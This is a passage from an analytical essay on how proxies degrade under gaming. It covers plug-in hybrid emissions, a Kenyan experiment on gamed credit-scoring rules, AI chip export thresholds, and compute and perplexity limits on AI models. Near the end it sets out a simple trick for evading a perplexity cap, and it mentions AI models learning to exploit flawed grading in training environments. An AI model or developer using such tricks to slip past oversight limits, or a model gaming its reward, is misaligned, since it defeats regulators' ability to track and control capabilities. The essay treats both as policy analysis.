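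This case counts against a general pessimism about proxies. After carmakers had adapted to the laboratory test, regulators could measure exhaust on the road, which is very close to the target behaviour, so they did not have to choose between accepting the pollution and banning something valuable. High emissions on the road resemble feature D in the worked example about manipulators, because a polluting car cannot easily avoid showing them and a clean car rarely does. The West Virginia project had shown that road tests were cheap, and the European Commission already had a working group on them before the scandal broke.

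### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. Its emissions therefore depend on how often people charge it, which no laboratory test can measure. Regulators fill the gap with an assumption called the *utility factor*, $U$, the share of distance that they expect the car to cover mainly on its battery. The official figure is

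$$C = U\,C_{\text{battery}} + (1-U)\,C_{\text{engine}}$$

where $C_{\text{battery}}$ and $C_{\text{engine}}$ are the laboratory emissions in each mode. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on its engine. With a utility factor of 80%, its official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives only 25% of the distance on electricity, the real figure is 112.5 grams, almost four times as high.

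Real plug-ins are about that bad or worse. Öko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles*, a German study of around one million plug-ins, found real emissions three to five times the official values. The cars used 5.9 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, compared with about 7 for ordinary combustion cars. In the fuel-meter data that Díaz and colleagues analysed, plug-ins registered in 2021 emitted 265% more than their official figure, and those registered in 2023 401% more.

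The gap is wider in the latest figures. Plug-ins registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Conventional cars averaged 169. Compared with plug-ins registered a year earlier, the official figure, which is the proxy, had fallen by 15% while real emissions had risen by 5%. This is probably due in part to the formula, which assigns a higher electric share to a car with a longer electric range. A bigger battery therefore lowers the official figure even if the owner never plugs the car in.

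This can happen without anyone cheating. A company may choose plug-in hybrids for their tax advantages and then pay its employees' fuel bills, which leaves the employees little reason to charge at home. The original assumption about charging was too optimistic, and carmakers had a strong incentive to design for it.

The EU planned to correct the utility factor in two steps. *Study finds PHEVs pump out 5 times more carbon than claimed* (Sanchez) reports a total drop from 80% to 34% by 2027. In the example above, this would raise the official figure from 30 grams to 99, still below the real 112.5. The German research project Ariadne (2025) judged the first step, which took effect in 2025, too optimistic and the second about right. Researchers quoted by the Swiss government warned against correcting the factor too strictly and wanted more support for charging, such as reliable chargers at home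 and at work.

The second step was due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission proposed to postpone it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, as Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports. The Commission said the delay would let carmakers invest in better plug-ins and encourage longer ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed it. The Commission wants the delay to apply retroactively from 29 November, but the European Parliament or the member states can still object.

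The range condition is a weak safeguard, since range is another proxy for electric driving and the formula already rewards it. Fuel-meter data are a much better measure and are already available. The latest set that the European Environment Agency describes covers 9.9 million cars and vans. The main obstacle for plug-ins is therefore that the correction would be expensive for carmakers and politically difficult while Chinese competitors gain ground in Europe.

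Carmakers can reasonably object that using the meters directly would penalise them for what their customers do. But they choose the battery's size, its charging speed and the electric motor's power, all of which affect how often people drive on electricity. The Commission has said it will update the utility factor regularly from 2030 using real driving data. EU law also requires it to assess whether it could start adjusting each manufacturer's emissions results that year to stop the gap from growing.

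## A field experiment in Kenya that measured the cost of gaming

Banks, drug makers and carmakers did not reveal how easily they could change a proxy until a rule had taken effect. In 2019 three researchers tried to measure this in advance. They paid people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones, estimated how hard each habit was to change, and used the estimates to write a decision rule that accounted for gaming. Then they showed some participants that rule and others an ordinary one, and compared the two rules' errors.

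### Strategic classification

The theory behind the experiment is *strategic classification*, the study of decision rules when the people being classified can react to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change the features the rule uses, at a cost both players know. Jury wants to accept the people who qualified before they changed anything, and Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest cost. Jury should therefore choose the rule that works best after Contestant has responded, which often differs from the rule that best fits the original data.

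Their example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books do better in class. If the school chooses pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children whose homes would have more than 100 books anyway, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to every family. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, any family with more than 60 books will buy the rest. If the cut-off is 140, only families that started with more than 100 will reach it, so the school gets the pupils it wanted, though some of their parents buy books they have no use for.

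This works only because a place is worth the same number of books to every family. If a place is worth 80 books to a rich family and 40 to a poor one, the cut-off of 140 admits rich children from homes that started with 61 books and rejects poor children from homes that started with 100. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, because a place would still be worth 40 more books to a rich family than to a poor one.

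Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as in the book example. They proved that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message but loses money by removing the link it exists to spread. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs was partly wrong. But the costs were the researchers' rough guesses, and no real spammer responded to the rule.

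### How far a person moves

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, wanted a version they could estimate from real behaviour. In their model a policymaker decides an amount, such as the size of a loan, from a list of measured behaviours $x$:

$$\pi(x) = \alpha + \beta^\top x$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ contains a weight for each behaviour. Everyone has a natural level of each behaviour, which is what they would do if nobody were scoring them. Moving from the natural level $x$ to some other level $x^*$ costs

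$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x^*-x)^\top C\,(x^*-x)$$

where $C$ is a table of costs. The cost is quadratic, so each further step away from normal is more expensive than the last. A person who wants the largest amount, net of this cost, moves to

$$x^* = x + C^{-1}\beta$$

With a single behaviour, each extra unit earns the weight $\beta$, and the marginal cost after a shift of $d$ is $cd$. The person stops when the marginal cost equals the weight, at $d = \beta/c$.

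Suppose a rule gives two behaviours weights of 3 and 1, and they cost 1 and 10 to change. The person shifts the first by 3/1 = 3 and the second by 1/10 = 0.1. The score rises by 9.1, and 9 of that comes from the first behaviour. The effort costs the person 4.55, half the value of the increase in score.

### Why it matters that people differ

If everyone has those same costs, everyone's score rises by 9.1. A policymaker who expects this can lower the constant by 9.1, so that each person gets the amount they would have got if nobody had gamed the rule. People have wasted their effort, but the proxy is as informative as before. In simulations that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, prediction errors stayed the same however low these costs were, as long as they were the same for everyone.

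Suppose two people have the same natural behaviour, but one finds it half as costly to change. That person shifts the two behaviours by 6 and 0.2 and gains 18.2 points, while the other gains 9.1. The constant can correct for the average gain, but it leaves the first person's score 4.55 points too high and the other's 4.55 too low. Decoupling does harm here because a high score may now mean either that someone is the kind of person the policymaker wants or only that they are good at gaming.

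The policymaker can limit the damage by reducing the weight on the behaviour that is easy to change. Gaming adds $\beta^2/c$ to the score for each behaviour, because the weight affects both how far people move and how much each unit of change adds to the score. Halving the first weight from 3 to 1.5 therefore cuts the gain from that behaviour by three quarters, and the gap between the two people falls from 9.1 to 2.35. The new rule will be somewhat less accurate if nobody games it, but more accurate when people do.

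Gaming can make a rule more accurate when the people a lender wants are also the ones who find gaming easy, because successful gaming then helps the lender identify them. In one simulation of this kind, the squared error of an ordinary rule fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people responded to it. When those people found gaming harder, the error rose to 80.1.

Companies more often deal with gaming by retraining, which means fitting a new rule to people's latest behaviour. In another simulation, where half the people found it ten times as hard to change their behaviour as the rest did, an ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. Retraining brought the error down to about 1,500, but the next round sent it back up to 4,200, and it kept swinging. The rule that allowed for gaming had an error of 6.9 in use. Retraining on the data from all earlier rounds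 brought the error down to 7.2, but only after the first two rules had failed.

### Putting a price on phone habits

Kenya suited this experiment because many people there borrow from apps that set credit limits based on how customers use their phones. In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding. Borrowers had reason to look for ways to raise their limits. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

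Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid small rewards instead. Working with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants came to the centre, answered a survey about their income and other matters, took a short intelligence test and installed the app. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures, including when participants called or texted, which apps they used and how charged the battery was. The researchers registered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of experiments in economics.

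Every Wednesday each participant could accept a new "challenge", which ran until the following Tuesday. In some weeks the challenge required nothing, so the researchers could observe people's natural behaviour. In others the app offered a reward for one habit, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the habit and the rate at random, and sometimes deducted money for a habit instead of paying for it. Because the rates were random, they could attribute differences in behaviour to the money and work out the cost of changing each habit.

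The costs varied enormously. The last column of this table applies the formula $\beta/c$ to a reward of one cent per action, for a person of ordinary gaming ability:

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost (cents per action squared) | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
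| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Sending more texts is easy, and getting more is almost as easy, presumably by asking friends. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask their contacts to call. Simple counts were easier to change than measures that depend on the whole week's pattern, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day.

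Many of the individual estimates are rough. For example, a direct comparison of weeks with and without rewards gives an estimate of about 25 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16. But the results as a whole leave little doubt that people changed the habits that were rewarded.

People also differed in how easily they could game the rules. Those who said they had advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average. Including differences that the survey didn't explain, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People differed most on the habits that were easy to change, while the hard ones tended to be hard for everybody. Easily changed habits are therefore a poor basis for a rule, because people change them a lot and some change them much more than others.

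### Paid to look like a high earner

From November 2019 to January 2020, participants faced complete decision rules. One challenge offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Others rewarded them for using their phones like someone who was intelligent, married, good with technology or popular.

The researchers wrote two rules for each target. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful features, and assumed that behaviour would not change. They chose the *strategy-robust* rule (or robust rule) to be as accurate as possible after people had responded to it as the model predicted. Each rule used at most three features so that people could follow it on a small screen.

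The two rules for income show the effect of the costs:

| Payment per action, in cents | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Calls were about 14 times as costly to change as texts sent, so the robust rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters. It dropped texts received and instead used evening texts, which were a little harder to change. By the formula, a person of ordinary ability could gain about 4.6 cents by changing their texts under the standard rule and 0.6 cents under the robust one. The gain from extra calls fell much less, from 0.8 to 0.6 cents.

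The experiment also randomly assigned who could see the rule. Some participants learned only the target and the reward. Others saw the payment for each action and had a calculator with sliders to try out different amounts. Across all the targets, only 39% of the estimated changes in behavior were in the direction that paid when people couldn't see the rule, compared with 75% when they could. In the income challenge, those who saw the rule sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

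### What it cost to publish the rule

The researchers used each person's true income, or other target, to calculate the payment that person would ideally have received. A rule's error is how far its actual payments typically missed that amount. The figures below come from the August 2026 appendix, pool all the targets, and cover 1,344 weekly results with secret rules and 2,544 with published ones. Standard errors are in brackets.

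| Typical error in dollars | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody games the rule | 3.66 (0.02) | 3.73 (0.02) |
| In use, secret | 3.78 (0.09) | 3.71 (0.06) |
| In use, published | 4.64 (0.16) | 4.13 (0.10) |

The standard rule performed 23% worse when published than when kept secret (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Publishing the robust rule instead would reduce performance by only 9.3% relative to the secret standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). The robust rule itself performed about 11% worse when published than when kept secret.

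In the pooled results, the published robust rule was 11% more accurate than the published standard rule, a difference that chance would seldom produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the advantage was 5%, which could easily have been due to chance because each published rule had fewer than 100 results. The pooled advantage remained when the researchers excluded people whom the app had earlier paid to change the same habits.

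CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a project summary from Columbia University, describes the tradeoff between transparency and performance as small in this setting. That is reasonable for the robust rule, but the phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. A policymaker who ignored phones and paid everybody the same would have had an error just 1% or 2% larger. Some targets, such as how many texts a person had sent in their first week, were presumably easier to predict. Still, when features are this weak, publishing a standard rule can easily leave the policymaker worse off than having no rule.

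The cost model was better at choosing a rule than at forecasting how much people would game it. It predicted an error of $4.03 for the published robust rules, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.81 for the published standard rules, far above the actual $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that encourage gaming, so rough estimates of the costs may be enough. They also found that the model needed to include unexplained differences in ability. Without them, it ranked the published rules no better than a model that assumed nobody would respond. This supports the argument that equal shifts do little harm.

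Rule-makers can often get only rough estimates of the costs of gaming. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations, a rule based on the guesses closed about four fifths of the gap in error between the standard income rule and the robust one. For intelligence, using the guesses made almost no difference.

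A simpler approach is to drop the features that are easiest to change. In simulations for income, a standard rule limited to the half of the features that were hardest to change had an error of $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for an unrestricted standard rule. Nearly all of the robust rule's benefit therefore came from avoiding the easily changed features. For intelligence, dropping those features removed enough useful information that the restricted rule did slightly worse than the unrestricted one.

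### How this differs from a ban

The payments were around $5, about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but much smaller than what a money launderer or a carmaker can gain by evading a rule. In the model, doubling every weight quadruples the points people gain from gaming, so the damage grows faster than the stakes. The trial cannot show whether this pattern holds at much higher stakes, where people might pay someone else to game the rule for them.

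Each challenge also lasted less than a week, and the next one often had a different target, so nobody had months to study a secret rule the way the fraudster with the SIM cards did. The results therefore probably overstate how well secrecy works. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is fragile because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

All the rules were linear and used at most three features, whereas a lender may combine hundreds in ways no customer could follow. The researchers also preferred targets for which their two rules differed noticeably. As they acknowledge, this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming, so 23% may be higher than the usual loss from publishing a standard rule. The trial lost one week of its final phase to a server failure. A coding error also slightly changed most of the robust rules in use, though the researchers estimate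 that the typical one still had 90% of the corrected version's advantage.

The most important difference from the other cases is that the app mostly paid people for showing a feature, while a ban punishes them for it. A mistaken penalty harms someone who did nothing wrong, whereas a mistaken payment costs the payer a few dollars. People may also respond differently to losing money than to earning it. When the app deducted money for a habit, participants seemed to change it less than the model predicted, although few faced such deductions. If this is generally true, people may give up a banned feature less readily than the measured costs suggest, so the ban would stay informative for longer and also keep catching innocent people who show the feature.

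The experiment also measured only how hard it is for a person to change a feature, not what a society would lose by banning it. The suspicion about remaining correlates depends on hard-to-change features also being the ones a society would lose a lot by banning, as with feature C in the worked example about manipulators. There was no obvious connection between the two in the phone features. Calls were much harder to change than texts and remained useful after people had seen the rule, but phone calls are hardly more valuable to Kenya than text messages.

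## Numerical limits on AI chips and AI models

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips that developers use to train AI models. In early November Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, announced one for Chinese customers that fell outside the limits. The company had some warning, since the government had told it in August to stop selling its best chips to China without a licence.

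### Chips built to fit the limits

American officials wanted to slow China's development of AI with military uses. Nobody can tell from a chip how its buyer will use it, so the rule relied on two measurements. One was a score for arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was the speed of the chip's links to other chips. The rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 and had links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. It therefore covered Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI work, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

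The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by making chips that missed just one. It kept the A100's computing speed, cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result as the A800. In March 2023 it did the same with the newer H100, calling the Chinese version the H800.

Slower links delay training somewhat, because a large model is spread over thousands of chips that have to wait while they exchange results. But engineers can work around this. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and reserved part of each chip's processing power to manage the traffic between chips. V3 was close to the best American models of its time. Giving up link speed therefore did only modest harm to Nvidia and its customers.

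The Commerce Department revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped link speed, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. To stop makers from selling several weak chips to do the work of a strong one, it also set lower limits that depended on *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Sales of the A800 and H800 to China ended, and Nvidia designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under one of the new limits, and has a density of 2.9, just under another.

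| Rule | Chips it applied to | Chip sold or proposed for China | That chip's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: licence needed | Score of 4,800 or more, and links of 600 GB/s or more | A800 | Score 4,992, links 400 GB/s |
| | | H800 | Score about 15,800, links 400 GB/s |
| October 2023: licence or advance notice needed | Score of 4,800 or more; or 2,400 with density of 1.6; or 1,600 with density of 3.2 | H20 | Score 2,368, density 2.9 |
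| January 2026: licences considered case by case | Score under 21,000, and memory speed under 6,500 GB/s | H200 | Score about 15,800, memory speed 4,800 GB/s |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so it is a poor chip for training. It is much better at running a finished model. To produce each word or fragment of a word, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, and the H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second against the H100's 3,350. Suppose a model takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read it 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so for a single user the "weaker" chip is about a fifth faster. (A chip that serves many people at once can use each reading for all of them. Arithmetic then matters more and the H20 falls behind.)

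Running models also became a bigger part of AI as developers released "reasoning" models from September 2024. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. So arithmetic speed became a worse proxy for a chip's usefulness partly because Nvidia designed around it and partly because the technology changed in a way no exporter had planned.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 as well, and for any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, the features Nvidia had kept. The company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and commitments. In July the government reversed course, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for a 25% share. The rule that followed in January 2026 set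 limits that both the H200 and AMD's MI325X met. AMD's chip scores about 20,900, against a limit of 21,000. Both chips were already on the market, so this time the government had fitted the limit to the chips.

### Which chip features ordinary products share

Arithmetic speed is the feature AI chips share most widely with other products, because video games also need a lot of it. The 2023 rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that scores about 5,300. Nvidia withdrew it from China and introduced the 4090 D, which has about a tenth fewer processing cores and scores just under 4,800. The rule exempted weaker chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres, so the exemption depended partly on how the seller described the product.

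Fast memory and fast links are much rarer in ordinary products. The RTX 4090's memory runs at about a quarter of the H20's speed, and the card lacks the special links that join Nvidia's data-centre chips. A limit on either feature would have affected some scientific computing but very few gamers. So the chip case gives little support to the claim that the correlates that remain after people adapt are the most harmful to ban. After Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 and 2023 rules, memory speed still tracked usefulness for running AI models, and the government could restrict it with little harm to the public, as it did for about three months. The obstacles were the value of the sales and a dispute over whether cutting China off would simply help Chinese chipmakers.

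### Training compute

Laws on AI models mostly use another number, *training compute*, which is the total count of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. For a language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that it uses for each fragment of text, and $D$ is the number of fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

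The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold at $10^{26}$ and applies its strictest requirements to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, also used $10^{26}$. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice would need about 8,000 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, and a cluster of 25,000 would need about four months.

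Training compute was a sensible proxy when legislators adopted it. The research group Epoch AI notes that when the EU drafted its AI Act, *pretraining*, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took up 90% to 99% of all training compute. More compute meant larger models trained on more data, and these were reliably more capable. Before training starts, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use, but no one can test the model until much later.

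Models can become more capable without adding much to the count of training computation. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model benefits from the computation used to train that model. A reasoning model can spend more computation on each question after training has finished, and researchers keep finding methods that get more out of every operation. The RAISE Act, as New York first passed it, also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new one cost more than $5 million, and California's count includes the later stages of training. Neither approach does much to account for better methods or for computation at the time of use.

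*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned about the second of these in January 2025, when companies were turning to reasoning as a new way to improve their models. That month, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it built by training V3 further with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, though its compute was roughly a third of the EU threshold. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

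### Whether developers have adapted to the thresholds

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Outsiders had assumed much more. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter there cautioned that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed that threshold.

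So some of the world's most capable models probably fall below California's threshold for frontier models. This is strong evidence that the proxy has weakened, but poor evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the law. Every operation costs money, so a developer has good reason to use fewer of them whether or not a threshold exists. Anthropic also said that in many cases the total was considerably lower than $10^{26}$, whereas a company that wanted to escape the rule with the least harm to its product would stay just under the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. And if even one of Anthropic's models crosses the threshold, the company still has the duties that California places on large frontier developers.

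Nvidia openly built products to fit the chip thresholds. By contrast, the evidence shows that training compute became a less accurate measure through ordinary technical progress, much as lending figures became unreliable in 1972 when banks began to compete. A developer may have trimmed a training run to stay under a threshold, but nothing published so far shows this, and developers rarely release figures exact enough for outsiders to check.

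The loss of accuracy matters even if nobody caused it on purpose. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would rely on inspectors watching large clusters of chips, because they assume that nobody can build a dangerous model without such a cluster. backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for these plans, and another commenter thought it meant secret projects would be easier than the planners had supposed. In reply, a commenter urged caution, saying that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. That commenter's rough guess was that a model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about $10^{26}$ operations, even with the better methods of 2026.

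### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

One way to allow for better methods is to measure what training achieves instead of how much computation it uses. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of limits that AI labs would agree on, with safeguards required before each increase.

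*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment, or *token*. If it gave the $i$-th token, $x_i$, the probability $p(x_i)$, then its average loss over $n$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i)$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options every time. Lower is better. Researchers call $L$ the log-perplexity or, when they measure it on a model fresh from its first stage of training, the *pretraining loss*.

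Pachocki argues that most of modern AI consists of ways to harness the intelligence that comes from this kind of prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone towards that might be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

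A limit of this kind would account for improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute threshold misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a staff member at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called such a limit much better than compute alone for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around.

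Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. David Manheim, who helped write the classification of Goodhart effects, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (posted on LessWrong as Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

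### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the comparison, in which the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

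| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These observed gains are not gaming, because OpenAI and Anthropic made them when nobody had proposed limiting perplexity. They show only that loss was already an incomplete proxy. They also come from a period that favors Kaplan's argument. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. Loss would therefore have been a bad guide to progress in those three years, though a better one in 2026.

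Kaplan's second objection is a prediction that developers could game the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains that a developer could change its training to worsen the loss figure without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Most tests are hard to game because a good score takes some ability, but this limit would reward a bad score, which takes none.

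A developer could easily evade a limit on loss with a crude change to its model. Suppose it multiplies every probability by 0.9 and always gives the remaining tenth to a meaningless token that never occurs. The loss rises by $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105, so a model at 0.76 would measure 0.865, close to GPT-4.5. The developer could restore the original model at any time by ignoring the meaningless token. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the more extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity no matter how capable it is.

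An inspector with access to the model would catch either trick. Subtler ones, such as leaving text like the test's out of the training data, might be difficult to tell from ordinary choices. In the discussion under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it was surely easy to raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the capabilities a developer cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivially easy, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Neither cited a test. No limit on perplexity exists yet, so no developer has had a reason to try gaming one.

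The third objection, also a prediction, is that labs unable to improve pretraining beyond some point would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. The Chinese report adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Models can learn to exploit flaws in the way a task is graded. If Kaplan is right, the limit would shift effort to a riskier method, much as a ban on one family of drugs moves the trade to another. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another worry in Anthropic's reply, that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train and then jump ahead once the limit rose.

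### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well their underlying pretrained models predicted new text, using perplexity. He then used linear regression to predict each model's capability score from its log-perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would remain under the limit (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

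On this estimate, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is right to say "at most", because the models come from a period when developers were also free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move money and staff to whatever it didn't restrict, and scores at fixed perplexity would probably rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Like Goodhart's regularities, the estimate describes behaviour under the old rules. Ivanov also doubts whether the trend carries over to the leading closed models. But halving the speed might still be worthwhile, and he points out that it could even be the right amount of slowing.

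### Thresholds as a first filter

All these thresholds are easier to justify if regulators use them to decide which models to examine rather than which to forbid. Training compute is known in advance, and it is so expensive that a threshold leaves out nearly every university and small company. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, which is closer to a bank filing a cash report than to a conviction for structuring. The EU's rules also allow both kinds of error to be corrected. A developer can argue that a model above $10^{25}$ operations poses no systemic risk, much like the affirmative defence proposed for shopkeepers, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or impact.

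Perplexity could work in a similar way, but only a low value would be informative. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks a model's loss generally indicates the least it can do, not the most. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to inspect a model closely, but a high loss doesn't rule out strong capabilities, since o3 is more capable than GPT-4o and has the same loss. Using loss this way also limits the damage from gaming, because a developer that falsified its loss would avoid only one of the triggers for inspection.

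The danger is that regulators treat a compute threshold as the whole rule rather than as a first filter. If most frontier models now train on less than $10^{26}$ operations, a regulator who examines only models above that threshold will miss most of them. Lowering the threshold helps for a while. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need about $10^{25}$ in two years, and the threshold must fall just as quickly to catch it. By then it may also catch many models that nobody considers dangerous.

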